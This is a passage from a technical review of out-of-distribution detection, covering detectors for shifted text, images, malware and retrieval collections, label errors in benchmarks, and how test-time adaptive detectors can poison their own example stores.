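| Encyclopedia entries in four classes | Entries in ten other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |

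The classifier's confidence ignores much of the text by design. Suppose a document has semantic features s, which help to predict its label y, and background features b, which don't. If the two are independent, then

p(y | s, b) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

Even a perfect classifier would be as confident about an unfamiliar style as about a familiar one, because background features such as style don't affect its prediction. Perplexity depends on every word, so it easily detects a change of style, but it is less sensitive to a new topic in a familiar style, which changes only some of the words.

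A simple classifier trained on examples of both ID and OOD text detected the changes of style and domain well using only word counts, with an AUROC of at least 0.967 on all 12 pairs. The two scores, by contrast, had no information about p_out, so each relied on an assumption instead. The evidence on changes of meaning is more limited because it comes from only two pairs.

A high AUROC doesn't always help the operator, either. The classifier trained on film reviews labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews. If the operator only wants to know whether a review is favourable, the detector should tolerate this drift. A perplexity threshold would flag most of the business reviews, and each flag would be a false alarm. Perplexity can't distinguish this case from another pair, where the classifier's accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on the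 new text and flagging that text would be useful.

Repeated phrases also lower a text's perplexity because they are easy to predict, so they make a strange text look ordinary. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) tested eight methods that developers can add to an existing text system. The methods had particular trouble with changes of style or domain, and with in-distribution texts with shuffled words.

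*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that no adjustment can fix detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty, because they measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, not whether the input came from a different distribution. The business reviews illustrate this objection well, but the news topics show that the two questions can have similar answers. The paper also considers density models poorly suited to the task.

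Detection with larger models still depends on their training data. Larson and Leach tested four models that link images to text and had not been trained on RVL-CDIP. They gave the models only the names of the sixteen categories. Using confidence as the score, these models separated contemporary in-scope pages from out-of-scope ones with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92. With the old tobacco pages as the in-scope data, the AUROCs were only 0.62 to 0.71. The image models trained on RVL-CDIP showed the opposite pattern. Each group did better with the kind of in-scope page it classified more accurately. With the energy score instead of confidence, two of the four image-text models, CLIP and SigLIP, did better on the old pages.

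Detectors for AI-written text show a similar dependence in recent tests. They learn from examples of both human and AI text, so they rely on a particular p_out as well as a particular p_in. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained detectors on nine of the ten subject areas in the MAGE benchmark and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each area in turn. A standard detector did much worse on the omitted area every time. Training on several benchmarks combined didn't fully solve the problem, and the paper notes that no training set can cover every area a detector may encounter.

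A change in the AI model also affects how well detectors work. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) trained detectors on text from one language model and tested them on text from another. Detectors did better when the two models' writing was harder to tell apart. They recognized text from Gemini 3 Pro well without training on it, apparently because its writing overlapped with that of several other models. A detector may therefore keep working on text from a new model, but only if that model writes like the old ones.

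*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) tested detectors on RAID, an external dataset with different human texts, different language models and 11 kinds of deliberate disguise. The AUROC of ImBD, which had done well on data like its training set, fell below 0.8. The paper reports that its own detector still gave reliable error rates, so a shift that makes one detector fail doesn't necessarily make others fail.

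### Unrealistic proportions and shuffled dates

Malware detection is a good test of assumptions about proportion and time, because researchers have large collections of dated Android apps and several estimates of how many are malicious. Malware classifiers learn from examples of malware, so they aren't pure OOD detectors. But new families of malware keep appearing, and a deployed classifier has to catch them without having seen them before.

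Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They varied the share of malware and whether the test apps were newer than the training apps. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

| Order of apps | Malware in training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
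|---|---|---|---|
| Dates shuffled | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Dates shuffled | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The bottom row is closest to real use. Earlier tests like the top row had made malware detection look almost solved. Shuffling the dates helps a classifier because apps from the same malware family resemble each other, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data. In real use, the first members of a new family arrive before anyone has labelled an example of it.

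DREBIN's F1 of 0.94 in the third row is no evidence that it could recognize later malware. When 90% of apps are malware, a detector that flagged every app would have an F1 of about 0.95, so the unrealistic proportion hid the effect of time on DREBIN's performance.

The proportion of malware in the training data also changed how readily the classifiers raised alarms. Pendlebury and colleagues trained DREBIN at each of the two proportions and tested each version at both. If its true and false positive rates don't depend on the share of malware in the test data, we can estimate them from the F1 scores on later apps.

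| Malware in training data | F1, 10% malware in test | F1, 90% malware in test | Implied TPR | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 45% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.94 | 91% | 24% |

Training on 90% malware had the same effect as setting a much lower threshold. If 10% of incoming apps were malware, about 30% of the second classifier's alarms would be correct, compared with about 80% of the first's. A developer who misjudged the proportion of malware would therefore build the wrong threshold into the classifier without choosing one.

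Nobody knew exactly what share of Android apps were malware. Pendlebury and colleagues cite estimates of about 6% from a company, about 8% from a measurement study, 6–10% from Google and 18.8% from AndroZoo, the archive that supplied their apps. They settled on 10%. If a detector caught 95% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of benign apps, 55% of its alarms would be correct at the lowest estimate and 81% at the highest. Estimates for one kind of software don't carry over to another. In some studies of desktop software, most downloads were malicious.

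An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) shows that putting the apps in date order and using a realistic proportion of malware isn't enough to make a test reliable. It compared five classifiers on two datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, that follow both rules and cover the same years. When trained on one year and tested on the next, DREBIN scored an average of 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. The other four also scored 0.16 to 0.20 lower on Transcendent.

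Performance also depended on the training year. On Transcendent, the MalScan classifier scored 0.42 when trained on 2015 data and 0.83 when trained on 2017 data. A developer who tested only the 2017 split would have expected about twice the performance found on the 2015 split.

Much of the poor performance came from differences in where the apps were sold. Classifiers trained and tested on apps from Google Play had F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.84, but the same classifiers scored between 0.23 and 0.30 on apps from other markets. Chow and colleagues also built a training set in which harmless apps came from one source and malware from the other. Classifiers trained on it scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on similar test data, but only between 0.06 and 0.08 when the researchers swapped the sources. The classifiers had mostly learned to recognize the market. A document detector could make the same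 mistake if all its ID examples came from one scanner and all its OOD examples from the web.

Even putting data in date order requires choosing which date to use, for web crawls as well as apps. An app has a creation date, a market upload date and the date an archive collected it. Old malware often reappears years later, so Chow and colleagues got a different mix of malware families for 2014–2018 when they sampled the archive as it stood in 2025 instead of 2019. They recommend the upload date because it shows what a market's users could have encountered at the time.

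### Judging a whole collection

Some operators need to make decisions about whole collections instead of single documents. For example, when a search system receives a new archive, its operators must decide whether to retrain before adding it. Ko and colleagues designed GradNormIR for this decision. It works with dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and return the documents closest to the query.

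No one has searched the new archive yet, so GradNormIR uses each document as a substitute query. It randomly blanks out about 2% of the document's encoding and treats the eight most similar documents as correct results. For each of those eight, it picks four other similar documents as wrong results. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how training on these examples would change the retriever's weights. A large gradient suggests that the retriever handles the document poorly.

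Ko and colleagues flag a document if the size of its gradient exceeds a cutoff set on 3,000 documents from Natural Questions, a dataset the retrievers had already trained on. They flag a collection if more than half of its documents exceed the cutoff. They tested this on ten collections from BEIR, a set of search benchmarks on subjects from finance to COVID-19. The table shows the results for the retriever Contriever. The last column is the share of relevant query–document pairs whose document appeared in the top 100 results.

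| Collection | Documents flagged | Found in top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 50.2% | 98.3% |
| Scidocs | 48.0% | 55.3% |
| DBPedia | 47.1% | 56.8% |
| FiQA | 43.3% | 59.8% |
| NFCorpus | 39.6% | 18.7% |
| TREC-COVID | 36.4% | 9.1% |
| Climate-FEVER | 22.8% | 72.4% |
| Quora | 13.7% | 98.8% |
| Touché | 11.1% | 96.1% |
| ArguAna | 8.7% | 96.8% |

Apart from SciFact, every collection with more than 30% of its documents flagged was harder to search than every collection with less. But with Contriever, the one-half rule would flag only SciFact, which it searches almost perfectly, and would accept TREC-COVID, the hardest collection. TREC-COVID scores low partly because each of its queries has hundreds of relevant documents and the measure counts only the top 100 results. With the other three retrievers, the rule would flag one, two and zero collections, respectively.

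These shares don't match the rest of the paper, which lists seven collections as OOD, including Touché, and reports retraining Contriever six times. Ko and colleagues also chose the one-half rule from average performance on the same ten collections, and an operator with a new archive has no such results. A limit of 30% would fit the table better, but choosing it now would repeat the mistake of setting the rule from results on these collections.

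The limit of one half is also odd because of how the cutoff is defined. Ko and colleagues describe it in one place as the median for known documents and in another as the average. If it is the median, half of the known documents exceed it by definition, so a fresh batch of ordinary documents would have about an even chance of being flagged. In practice, far fewer than half of the documents in most of the new collections exceeded the cutoff, which suggests that the gradient measures more than unfamiliarity. The gradient probably also depends on how similar a collection's documents are to one another, since the method takes its substitute results from the collection itself.

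GradNormIR does better at comparisons. Averaged over the collections, the share of flagged documents found in the top 100 was 4 to 8 percentage points lower than the share of all documents. This gap was larger than for any of three rival methods, but most flagged documents were still easy to find. Ko and colleagues also used the share flagged to choose among four retrievers, which requires no absolute limit. They picked the best one for five of the ten collections and came within five points of the best for the others.

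Another GradNormIR experiment simulated an archive that changes over time by adding the ten collections in alphabetical order. Without retraining, Contriever's performance fell to about 80% of that of retrievers trained separately for each collection. With retraining, it stayed around 90%. From the sixth collection on, retraining only on the collections that GradNormIR selected worked better than retraining on every one. This result is useful for limiting retraining, but the simulated changes are much more abrupt than most real ones. Each collection arrived complete and separate from the others, whereas a real archive might get 1% of its new documents from an unfamiliar source.

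A rule about halves can't notice a π of 1%, but a statistical test on the average score can if the sample is large enough. Suppose that OOD documents score d standard deviations higher than ID documents on average. A proportion π of them then raises the average of the whole collection by πd. To detect this 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (πd)²

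new documents, if the sample of ID documents for comparison is much larger. (If the two samples are the same size, each must be about twice as large.) With d = 2, this gives about 200 documents when π is 10%, 20,000 when π is 1% and two million when π is 0.1%. Each time OOD data become ten times rarer, the test needs a hundred times as many documents.

Counting extreme scores is more efficient than comparing mean scores when the OOD and in-distribution means are two standard deviations apart (d = 2). If scores are normally distributed, a threshold with an FPR of 1% catches about 37% of the OOD documents. When 1% of the collection is OOD (π = 1%), the flagged share rises from 1% to about 1.36%. A test needs about 6,500 documents to detect that rise, while a test on mean scores needs about 20,000.

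Both tests also react to drift. An increase of 0.02 standard deviations in the average ID score affects the first test as much as a π of 1%, and an increase of about 5% in the spread of ID scores does the same to the second. Balachandran found changes in spread even between the training and test parts of benchmarks. A larger sample doesn't help, because it also makes the test more sensitive to harmless changes. An archive that receives 1,000 documents a day would also need 20 days to collect 20,000, and a two-day burst could be over before the test detected it.

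### When the labels are wrong

All these measurements require someone to decide which inputs are OOD, and that decision can be wrong. Larson and Leach found that studies of RVL-CDIP had counted receipts and business cards as OOD documents, although the benchmark's "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards. The researchers could hardly have known, because the benchmark's creators never published definitions of its categories.

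Mistakes of this kind make a detector look worse than it is. If a share c of the supposed OOD data is really ID, the test measures

measured TPR = (1 − c) TPR + c FPR

Suppose a fifth of the OOD test pages are business cards, which the detector should accept. If the detector has a true TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5%, its measured TPR is 49%. A perfect detector would have a measured TPR of 80%, and a developer who tried to raise that figure would be training the detector to reject business cards.

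The ID data contain errors too. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages and found wrong labels on about 10.5% of them. They marked 2,511 of the 40,000 test pages "unknown" and couldn't move them to a correct category. If those pages belong to none of the sixteen categories, about 6% of the supposedly ID test data is OOD. A detector that correctly flagged them would get a higher measured FPR. A developer who set a threshold on these pages would probably set it too high, as with a contaminated reserve.

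About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Shuffling dates creates a similar overlap within malware families. Because the model was trained on nearly identical pages, the old test pages may be easier to separate from OOD pages than new invoices and letters would be. Larson and Leach raise this possibility but didn't measure its effect on detection.

Some of the detectors' apparent weakness came from wrong labels in their training data. Larson and Leach corrected the labels and trained the models again. With confidence as the score, the AUROC for separating contemporary in-scope pages from out-of-scope pages rose for every model. For LayoutLMv3, a successor to LayoutLMv2, it rose from 0.83 to 0.92. Models that use only the page image improved by 0.08 to 0.10 but still reached no more than 0.79. In the image models for which Larson and Leach compared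 average confidence, it rose more on in-scope pages than on out-of-scope ones, which made the two groups easier to separate.

In malware research, many apps are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. Researchers usually label an app by how many antivirus programs on VirusTotal flag it. If they label apps with at least four flags as harmful and apps with none as harmless, they leave out every app with one, two or three. Chow and colleagues calculate that this excludes more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps flagged by at least one program.

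Rebuilding APIGraph with lower agreement requirements reduced the best classifier's average score over the dataset's last 18 months. The score was 0.84 on the original dataset, which required 15 programs to agree, 0.79 when the requirement was four, and 0.68 when it was two. A detector in use also has to decide about the doubtful apps, so tests that leave them out will overestimate how well it works.

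## What happens to detectors that keep learning from the data they meet?

Some detectors update themselves throughout deployment to keep up with a changing corpus, which is called test-time adaptation. An adaptive detector takes each batch of unlabelled inputs as it arrives, predicts which ones are OOD, and uses those predictions to adjust its score. WOODS and SAL also learn from deployment data, but they train only once, on a stored sample.

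A detector that keeps learning can collect examples of OOD documents as they arrive, instead of relying only on assumptions about π and p_out. If the OOD documents turn out to be sheet music, it will soon have examples of sheet music to compare new documents with, and if court filings start to arrive next year, it will have examples of those too. But nobody checks the labels it gives these documents. If it labels them badly, it will train on its own mistakes, and the share of its labels that are wrong depends on π.

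### Storing examples for comparison

In *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue for adaptation using an example with two normal distributions. ID data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and OOD data have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A detector built from ID data alone might flag points above 1.96, which catches about 53% of the OOD points. If the detector learns roughly where the OOD points lie, it can lower its threshold to 1.35 and catch 90% of them, but the share of ID points it wrongly flags rises from 2.5% to about 9%.

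Lowering the threshold from 1.96 to 1.35 is worthwhile only if OOD data are common. If both kinds of error are equally bad, 1.35 is the best threshold when π is about one third. When π is 1%, the lower threshold triples the errors, from 2.9% of all inputs to 8.9%. An adaptive detector that learns p_out therefore also needs to learn π.

The AdaODD method starts with a bank of features from the training images. It scores a new image by its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the bank. It adds the image to the bank, with its guessed label, only if the score is well to one side of the threshold.

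Later OOD images will be close to the stored OOD examples, and a short distance normally means that an image is ID, so without a correction the detector could accept them. AdaODD therefore multiplies distances to stored OOD examples by a factor greater than 1. Suppose the threshold is a distance of 1, the score uses only the nearest neighbour, and a new image is 1.4 from the nearest ID example and 0.7 from a stored OOD one. Without the factor, the image would pass as ID because 0.7 is below the threshold. With a factor of 2, the 0.7 counts as 1.4 and the detector flags the image.

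Newer methods also limit the size of the bank. *TTL* (2026) uses models that link images to text, and learns text features that represent OOD data. When its bank is full, it keeps only the features least similar to the known classes. *TINS* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.985 on image benchmarks, which varied by only 0.0004 across three random orders of the test data. But a random order spreads OOD images through the stream, so this result is weak evidence of how the method handles bursts.

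### When ID and OOD data drift together

Storing examples doesn't by itself deal with drift, since old ID examples become less representative. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DART, a method that follows both ID and OOD data as they drift. It assumes that the two drift together, as when fog affects every picture from a car's camera, and that the environment limits what OOD data can occur. The camera may record an unfamiliar type of vehicle, for example, but not a medical scan.

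DART keeps two points in the classifier's feature space, one for the average ID image and one for the average OOD image. It works as follows:

1. In the first batch, it divides the images into two groups by the classifier's confidence and averages the features of each group.
2. In each later batch, it scores every image by its distance from one point relative to the other, and splits the batch at the threshold that best separates the scores into two groups.
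3. It drops images that are unusually far from their group's point, then moves each point a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.
4. Every tenth batch, it checks whether the two points have swapped places, and corrects them if so.

It does this in several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise damage different layers.

Lee and colleagues tested DART on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and snow. With a large general collection as ID data, its average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the best of the other methods. Detectors that compared the corrupted images with clean training images often did worse than guessing, and one based on nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.38. With small photographs in a hundred categories as ID data, DART reached 0.78, while OODD, a method that keeps a growing store of OOD-looking images,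 reached 0.84.

In these tests, half of the images in every batch were OOD. The next table shows the results for other proportions, with uncorrupted photographs as ID data and pictures of plants and animals as OOD data.

| OOD share of each batch | How DART started | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | From the stream itself | 0.965 |
| 20% | From the stream itself | 0.939 |
| 10% | From the stream itself | 0.703 |
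| 10% | Five batches with equal numbers of ID and OOD images | 0.962 |
| 1% | Five batches with equal numbers of ID and OOD images | 0.892 |

DART always splits a batch into two groups, even if almost every image is ID. When OOD images are rare, ID images probably make up much of the group it treats as OOD, and the OOD point moves towards the ID data.

Starting with balanced batches and then moving the points more slowly largely solves this, but it requires knowing which images are OOD, which adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary. At DART's usual batch size of 200, five balanced batches contain 500 OOD images. If π is 1%, about 50,000 images have to arrive to supply that many, and someone has to pick out the OOD ones.

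The method also depends on ID and OOD data drifting in similar ways. When Lee and colleagues corrupted the ID images severely and the OOD images only slightly, the AUROC fell to 0.003, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The classifier was probably less confident about the badly damaged ID images than about the OOD ones, so the check for swapped points failed. Lee and colleagues think such a difference is unlikely within one environment. That is reasonable for a camera on a car, but an archive receives documents from many senders and could easily get blurred scans of invoices alongside clean digital sheet music.

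DART coped well with two sources of OOD images at once, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95. With five sources, the AUROC was 0.68.

### Starting agnostic and learning p_out in use

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree that deployment limits p_out. Detectors trained only on ID data usually treat p_out as close to uniform, but the OOD images a hospital's system receives will come from that hospital's scanners and patients. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that a detector should start without assumptions about p_out and gradually learn about it from evidence.

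Their method, CSO, begins with a score σ_in(x) that measures how far an image is from known ID images. After each batch, it labels the images it has collected, using a threshold that 95% of the training images pass. It then calculates a second score, σ_out(x), in the same way from the images it labelled OOD, and combines the two:

s(x) = σ_in(x) − λ σ_out(x)

CSO treats an image as suspicious if it is far from the ID images and close to the supposed OOD ones. The weight λ is zero when there are no supposed OOD images, and grows as the estimates based on them become more stable. CSO also trains an ordinary classifier on the same guessed labels. The classifier's influence grows with the number of images labelled OOD, and once there are 300, only the classifier is used.

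Doorenbos and colleagues tested CSO on three kinds of medical image, with a π of 10% or 20%. The streams were short and contained only about 25 to 100 OOD images each. CSO's AUROC, averaged over time and the three tests, was 0.886, compared with 0.847 for a fixed detector. But four of the six other methods that learned from the stream did worse than the fixed detector. SAL, which did well with large wild samples, averaged only 0.607.

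Every method that learned from the stream did better when OOD images made up a larger share of it, even though the number of OOD images per batch stayed at ten. This may be because a larger share leaves fewer ID images to be mistaken for OOD. A threshold that 95% of ID images pass wrongly labels the other 5% as OOD. If π is 20%, ten OOD images arrive with 40 ID images, and about two of the 40 are mislabelled. If π is 1%, the same ten arrive with 990 ID images, and about 50 of those are mislabelled, so at least five out of six images labelled OOD would be ID.

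Even a few correctly labeled examples help a great deal. On a standard set of small photographs, CSO's starting score had an AUROC of 0.876 with no OOD examples. Its combined score reached 0.918 with five confirmed OOD examples and 0.927 with ten. A reviewer who audits an archive's traffic could supply that many.

### Updating the model's weights

Other methods change the classifier itself, mainly to keep it accurate as the ID data drifts. Most do this by reducing entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. If the classifier gives a blurred photograph of a dog a 60% probability of being a dog, the update changes the weights to raise that probability. This often restores some of the accuracy lost to the blur.

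Lowering entropy on an OOD image makes the classifier more confident about an object it has no class for. Some methods therefore try to separate ID from OOD images first, then lower entropy on the supposed ID images and raise it on the supposed OOD ones, so each sorting mistake pushes the weights in the wrong direction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, tested how well simple scores separate the two on four sets of corrupted images. Even with the best possible threshold, which requires labels to find, the scores sorted only 60% to 76% of images correctly.

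Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured how adaptation affects both classification and OOD detection. In one test, half of each batch was ID data, corrupted photographs of animals and vehicles, and the other half was corrupted images of house numbers. Without adaptation, the classifier labelled 81.7% of ID images correctly, and its AUROC for detection was 0.78. Tent, which lowers entropy on every image, raised accuracy to 85.3% but reduced the AUROC to 0.70. UniEnt, which raises entropy on supposed OOD images, reached 84.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.87. An operator who looked only at accuracy could choose Tent without noticing that it had made detection worse.

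The methods' own filters were also unreliable. SAR's filter skips high-entropy images and images that would cause unstable updates, but it rejected only 9% of the house numbers in this test.

Li and Shelhamer then varied the share of OOD images in each batch. They used a harder pair of datasets, with corrupted photographs in a thousand categories as ID data and photographs of similar but unknown objects as OOD data. In the table, accuracy is the share of ID images that the classifier labelled correctly. OSTTA leaves out images on which the classifier's confidence drops after an update. The last two rows show SAR in networks with other normalization layers.

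| Method | Accuracy at 25%, 50% and 75% OOD | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2%, 18.2%, 18.2% | 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 |
| OSTTA | 40.1%, 38.3%, 35.0% | 0.44, 0.43, 0.42 |
| UniEnt | 36.7%, 35.5%, 32.4% | 0.47, 0.50, 0.54 |
| SAR, batch normalization | 29.6%, 26.3%, 18.4% | 0.41, 0.41, 0.44 |
| SAR, group normalization | 35.3%, 30.2%, 28.7% | 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 |
| SAR, layer normalization | 54.4%, 53.7%, 55.6% | 0.69, 0.69, 0.71 |

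OSTTA doubled the classifier's accuracy and lost only five points as the OOD share tripled. SAR with batch normalization lost 11 points, which left it no better than a classifier that had never adapted.

In Li and Shelhamer's results, UniEnt's AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.54 as the OOD share increased, perhaps because it had more OOD images to learn from. This contradicts their statement that accuracy and all the detection measures consistently get worse. But most of these AUROCs are so close to 0.5 that the changes have little practical meaning. Apart from SAR with layer normalization, none of these methods could usefully detect the unknown objects at any proportion.

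Normalization layers rescale the numbers inside a network to keep them in a stable range. Batch normalization calculates the scale from the whole batch, so the OOD images in a batch change how the network processes the ID images. Group and layer normalization calculate it from each image separately. Layer normalization was the most stable in these tests, although the paper's conclusion describes group normalization as the most stable. The network with layer normalization also had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. Still, it suggests that an operator who expects π to vary should avoid batch normalization if the model will adapt.

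### How a store of examples can poison itself

Balachandran studied how detectors that store examples behave over time, using text and document features as well as images. One detector keeps a store of supposed OOD examples. It adds a fixed share of each batch, choosing the most unusual-looking inputs, and gives higher scores to inputs that resemble the stored examples.

If a batch contains no OOD data, the detector still has to add something, so it adds the most unusual ID inputs. Similar ID inputs then get higher scores in the next batch, which makes the detector more likely to add them too. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning.

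Let ρ be the share of the store that is wrong, meaning ID. Balachandran found that the share of new entries that are wrong follows a straight line:

wrong share of new entries = a + bρ

Here a is the share that would be wrong even if the store were perfect, and b measures how strongly old mistakes cause new ones. If new entries contain a larger share of mistakes than the store does, ρ rises, and if they contain a smaller share, it falls. It settles where the two are equal. Setting ρ = a + bρ gives, for b below 1,

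ρ = a / (1 − b)

with a maximum of 1, since no more than the whole store can be wrong. If b is 1 or more, the store eventually becomes entirely wrong, however small a is (as long as it isn't zero).

If a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, 5% of new entries are wrong when the store is perfect. When 5% of the store is wrong, 7.5% of new entries are, so the store gets worse. When 10% of the store is wrong, 10% of new entries are wrong too, and its error rate stops rising. If b is 0.945 instead, the store settles at 0.05/0.055, or about 91% wrong. The detector starts with the same 5% error rate in both cases, but feedback multiplies it by about 18 in the second case and by 2 in the first.

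Balachandran's measurements are close to the second case. Across all tests combined, a was 0.048 and b was 0.947, which again gives about 91%. For document features alone, a was 0.066 and b was 0.944, so the formula gives more than 1 and the whole store would end up wrong.

These averages hide a large difference between the results for common and rare OOD data. Balachandran also fitted the line separately for each π, and the last column below shows the results of applying the formula to those fits.

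| Proportion π | a | b | Share of the store that ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

Detectors that keep learning are most at risk when OOD data are rare, though feedback adds almost nothing to that risk when the OOD proportion π is 1%. If a detector stores a tenth of its inputs as OOD and only 1% of inputs are OOD, at least 90% of the stored entries must be wrong, even if its score is perfect. Feedback matters more when π is 10%, where it raises the share of wrong entries from 17% to 74%. The feedback is stronger still when π is 50%, but it has little effect because there are few initial mistakes to amplify.

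In bursty streams with a π of at most 10%, adaptation lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.163 on average. When Balachandran repeated the tests with new random seeds, the loss was 0.114, so its size is uncertain. At a π of 1%, bursty streams reduced the AUROC in all 96 settings, by up to 0.41.

An operator might not notice that a detector had been poisoned. The poisoned detector's false positive rate tended to fall towards zero because it flagged almost nothing. An archive would therefore receive fewer alarms than before, which would look like an improvement unless somebody also checked the documents that passed.

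Storing supposed ID examples was much safer, with an average loss of 0.026. When OOD data are rare, nearly everything that looks ID is ID, so the detector seldom stores an OOD example by mistake. But there was also little to gain, since adding thousands of examples that really were ID changed the AUROC by less than 0.005.

Balachandran describes this second detector as similar to AdaODD, but the original AdaODD stores both kinds of example and can store none. The measured values of a and b come from detectors that must store a fixed share of each batch. Reducing that share helped but didn't solve the problem. In a smaller set of bursty tests, lowering it from half of each batch to 5% cut the average loss from 0.37 to 0.08.

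### Breaking the loop with a frozen reserve

When a detector stores data it meets in deployment, its mistakes can lead to more mistakes, because what it has already stored influences what it stores next. Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, chooses what to store by comparing each input with a reserve of in-distribution data collected before deployment. The reserve never changes, so mistakes in the store can't cause more mistakes.

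WARDEN uses this reserve to calculate a conformal p-value for each input. At the paper's settings, an input needs a p-value of about 0.006 or less to enter the store, and the threshold is stricter when few inputs in the batch look unusual. A batch with no OOD data will therefore usually add nothing. In a batch of 64, the expected number of wrong entries is at most about 0.6, whatever the store already contains. In the main tests, the share of wrong entries in WARDEN's store never exceeded 11.1%, while the unprotected store was more than 90% wrong in bursty streams with rare OOD data. When Balachandran repeated the tests with new random seeds, WARDEN's share ended above 11.1% in only six runs, and in each of those its store held fewer than ten examples.

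The limit on wrong entries holds even if an adversary writes the OOD data, because wrong entries are ID inputs, which the adversary doesn't control. But the adversary can still evade detection. When Balachandran moved OOD inputs halfway towards their nearest ID neighbours, WARDEN's TPR fell from 61.5% to 4.1%, though its FPR didn't rise.

However, the protected store doesn't improve detection. WARDEN ranks inputs with the original fixed score, so its AUROC can't change. It uses the store only to raise extra alarms, and reserves half of the permitted FPR for them. These alarms caught almost nothing new. A fixed detector that used all of the permitted FPR had a TPR about 11 percentage points higher.

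A frozen reserve also brings back the assumption that ID data stay the same. In these tests, the reserve came from the same data as the ID inputs in the stream. After drift, more ordinary inputs would get very low p-values and enter the store. Updating the reserve from unlabelled traffic would bring back the feedback loop. An operator could safely update it with randomly audited documents, since a reviewer has checked them.

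### Are bursts harmless?

Li and Shelhamer also tested bursts by placing one, two or three batches of OOD images between batches of ID images, and found that they had little effect on accuracy. With one OOD batch for each ID batch, half of all the images are OOD, and OSTTA's accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 38.3% when every batch was an even mixture. With three OOD batches for each ID batch, it was 35.1%, compared with 35.0% for mixed batches with the same overall share of OOD images. UniEnt's accuracy also barely changed.

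SAR with batch normalization and OSTTA were exceptions. SAR's accuracy was 13.9% with one OOD batch between ID batches, about half of what it was with evenly mixed batches. OSTTA's AUROC fell from 0.44 to 0.39 as the bursts grew from one batch to three. Li and Shelhamer also found that updates during a burst made the classifier more confident about OOD images, when a detector needs it to be less confident.

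Even so, these effects are much smaller than the collapse that Balachandran found, probably mostly because the methods differ. OSTTA and SAR update weights and don't store data. They were built for batches that contain only ID images, and their filters can skip many of the images in an OOD batch. Balachandran's detector, by contrast, works well on a batch full of OOD data, but when a batch contains none, it has to store ID data by mistake.

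The proportion of OOD data differed just as much between the two studies. In Li and Shelhamer's streams, at least half of the batches contained only OOD images. In Balachandran's, OOD data made up at most 10% of the inputs, so when it came in bursts, there were long stretches with none. Balachandran measured the loss of AUROC in detectors that worked well before they adapted, whereas Li and Shelhamer mainly report a decline in accuracy on ID images. Their AUROCs were already near chance, so detection could not get much worse.

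The archive with two days of bursts is much closer to Balachandran's streams. Suppose its detector stores the ten most unusual documents each day. If ten OOD documents arrived every day, a detector with a perfect score would store only OOD documents. With 500 on each of two days and none on the other 98, it would store at most 20 OOD documents and at least 980 ID ones, so at least 98% of its store would be wrong.
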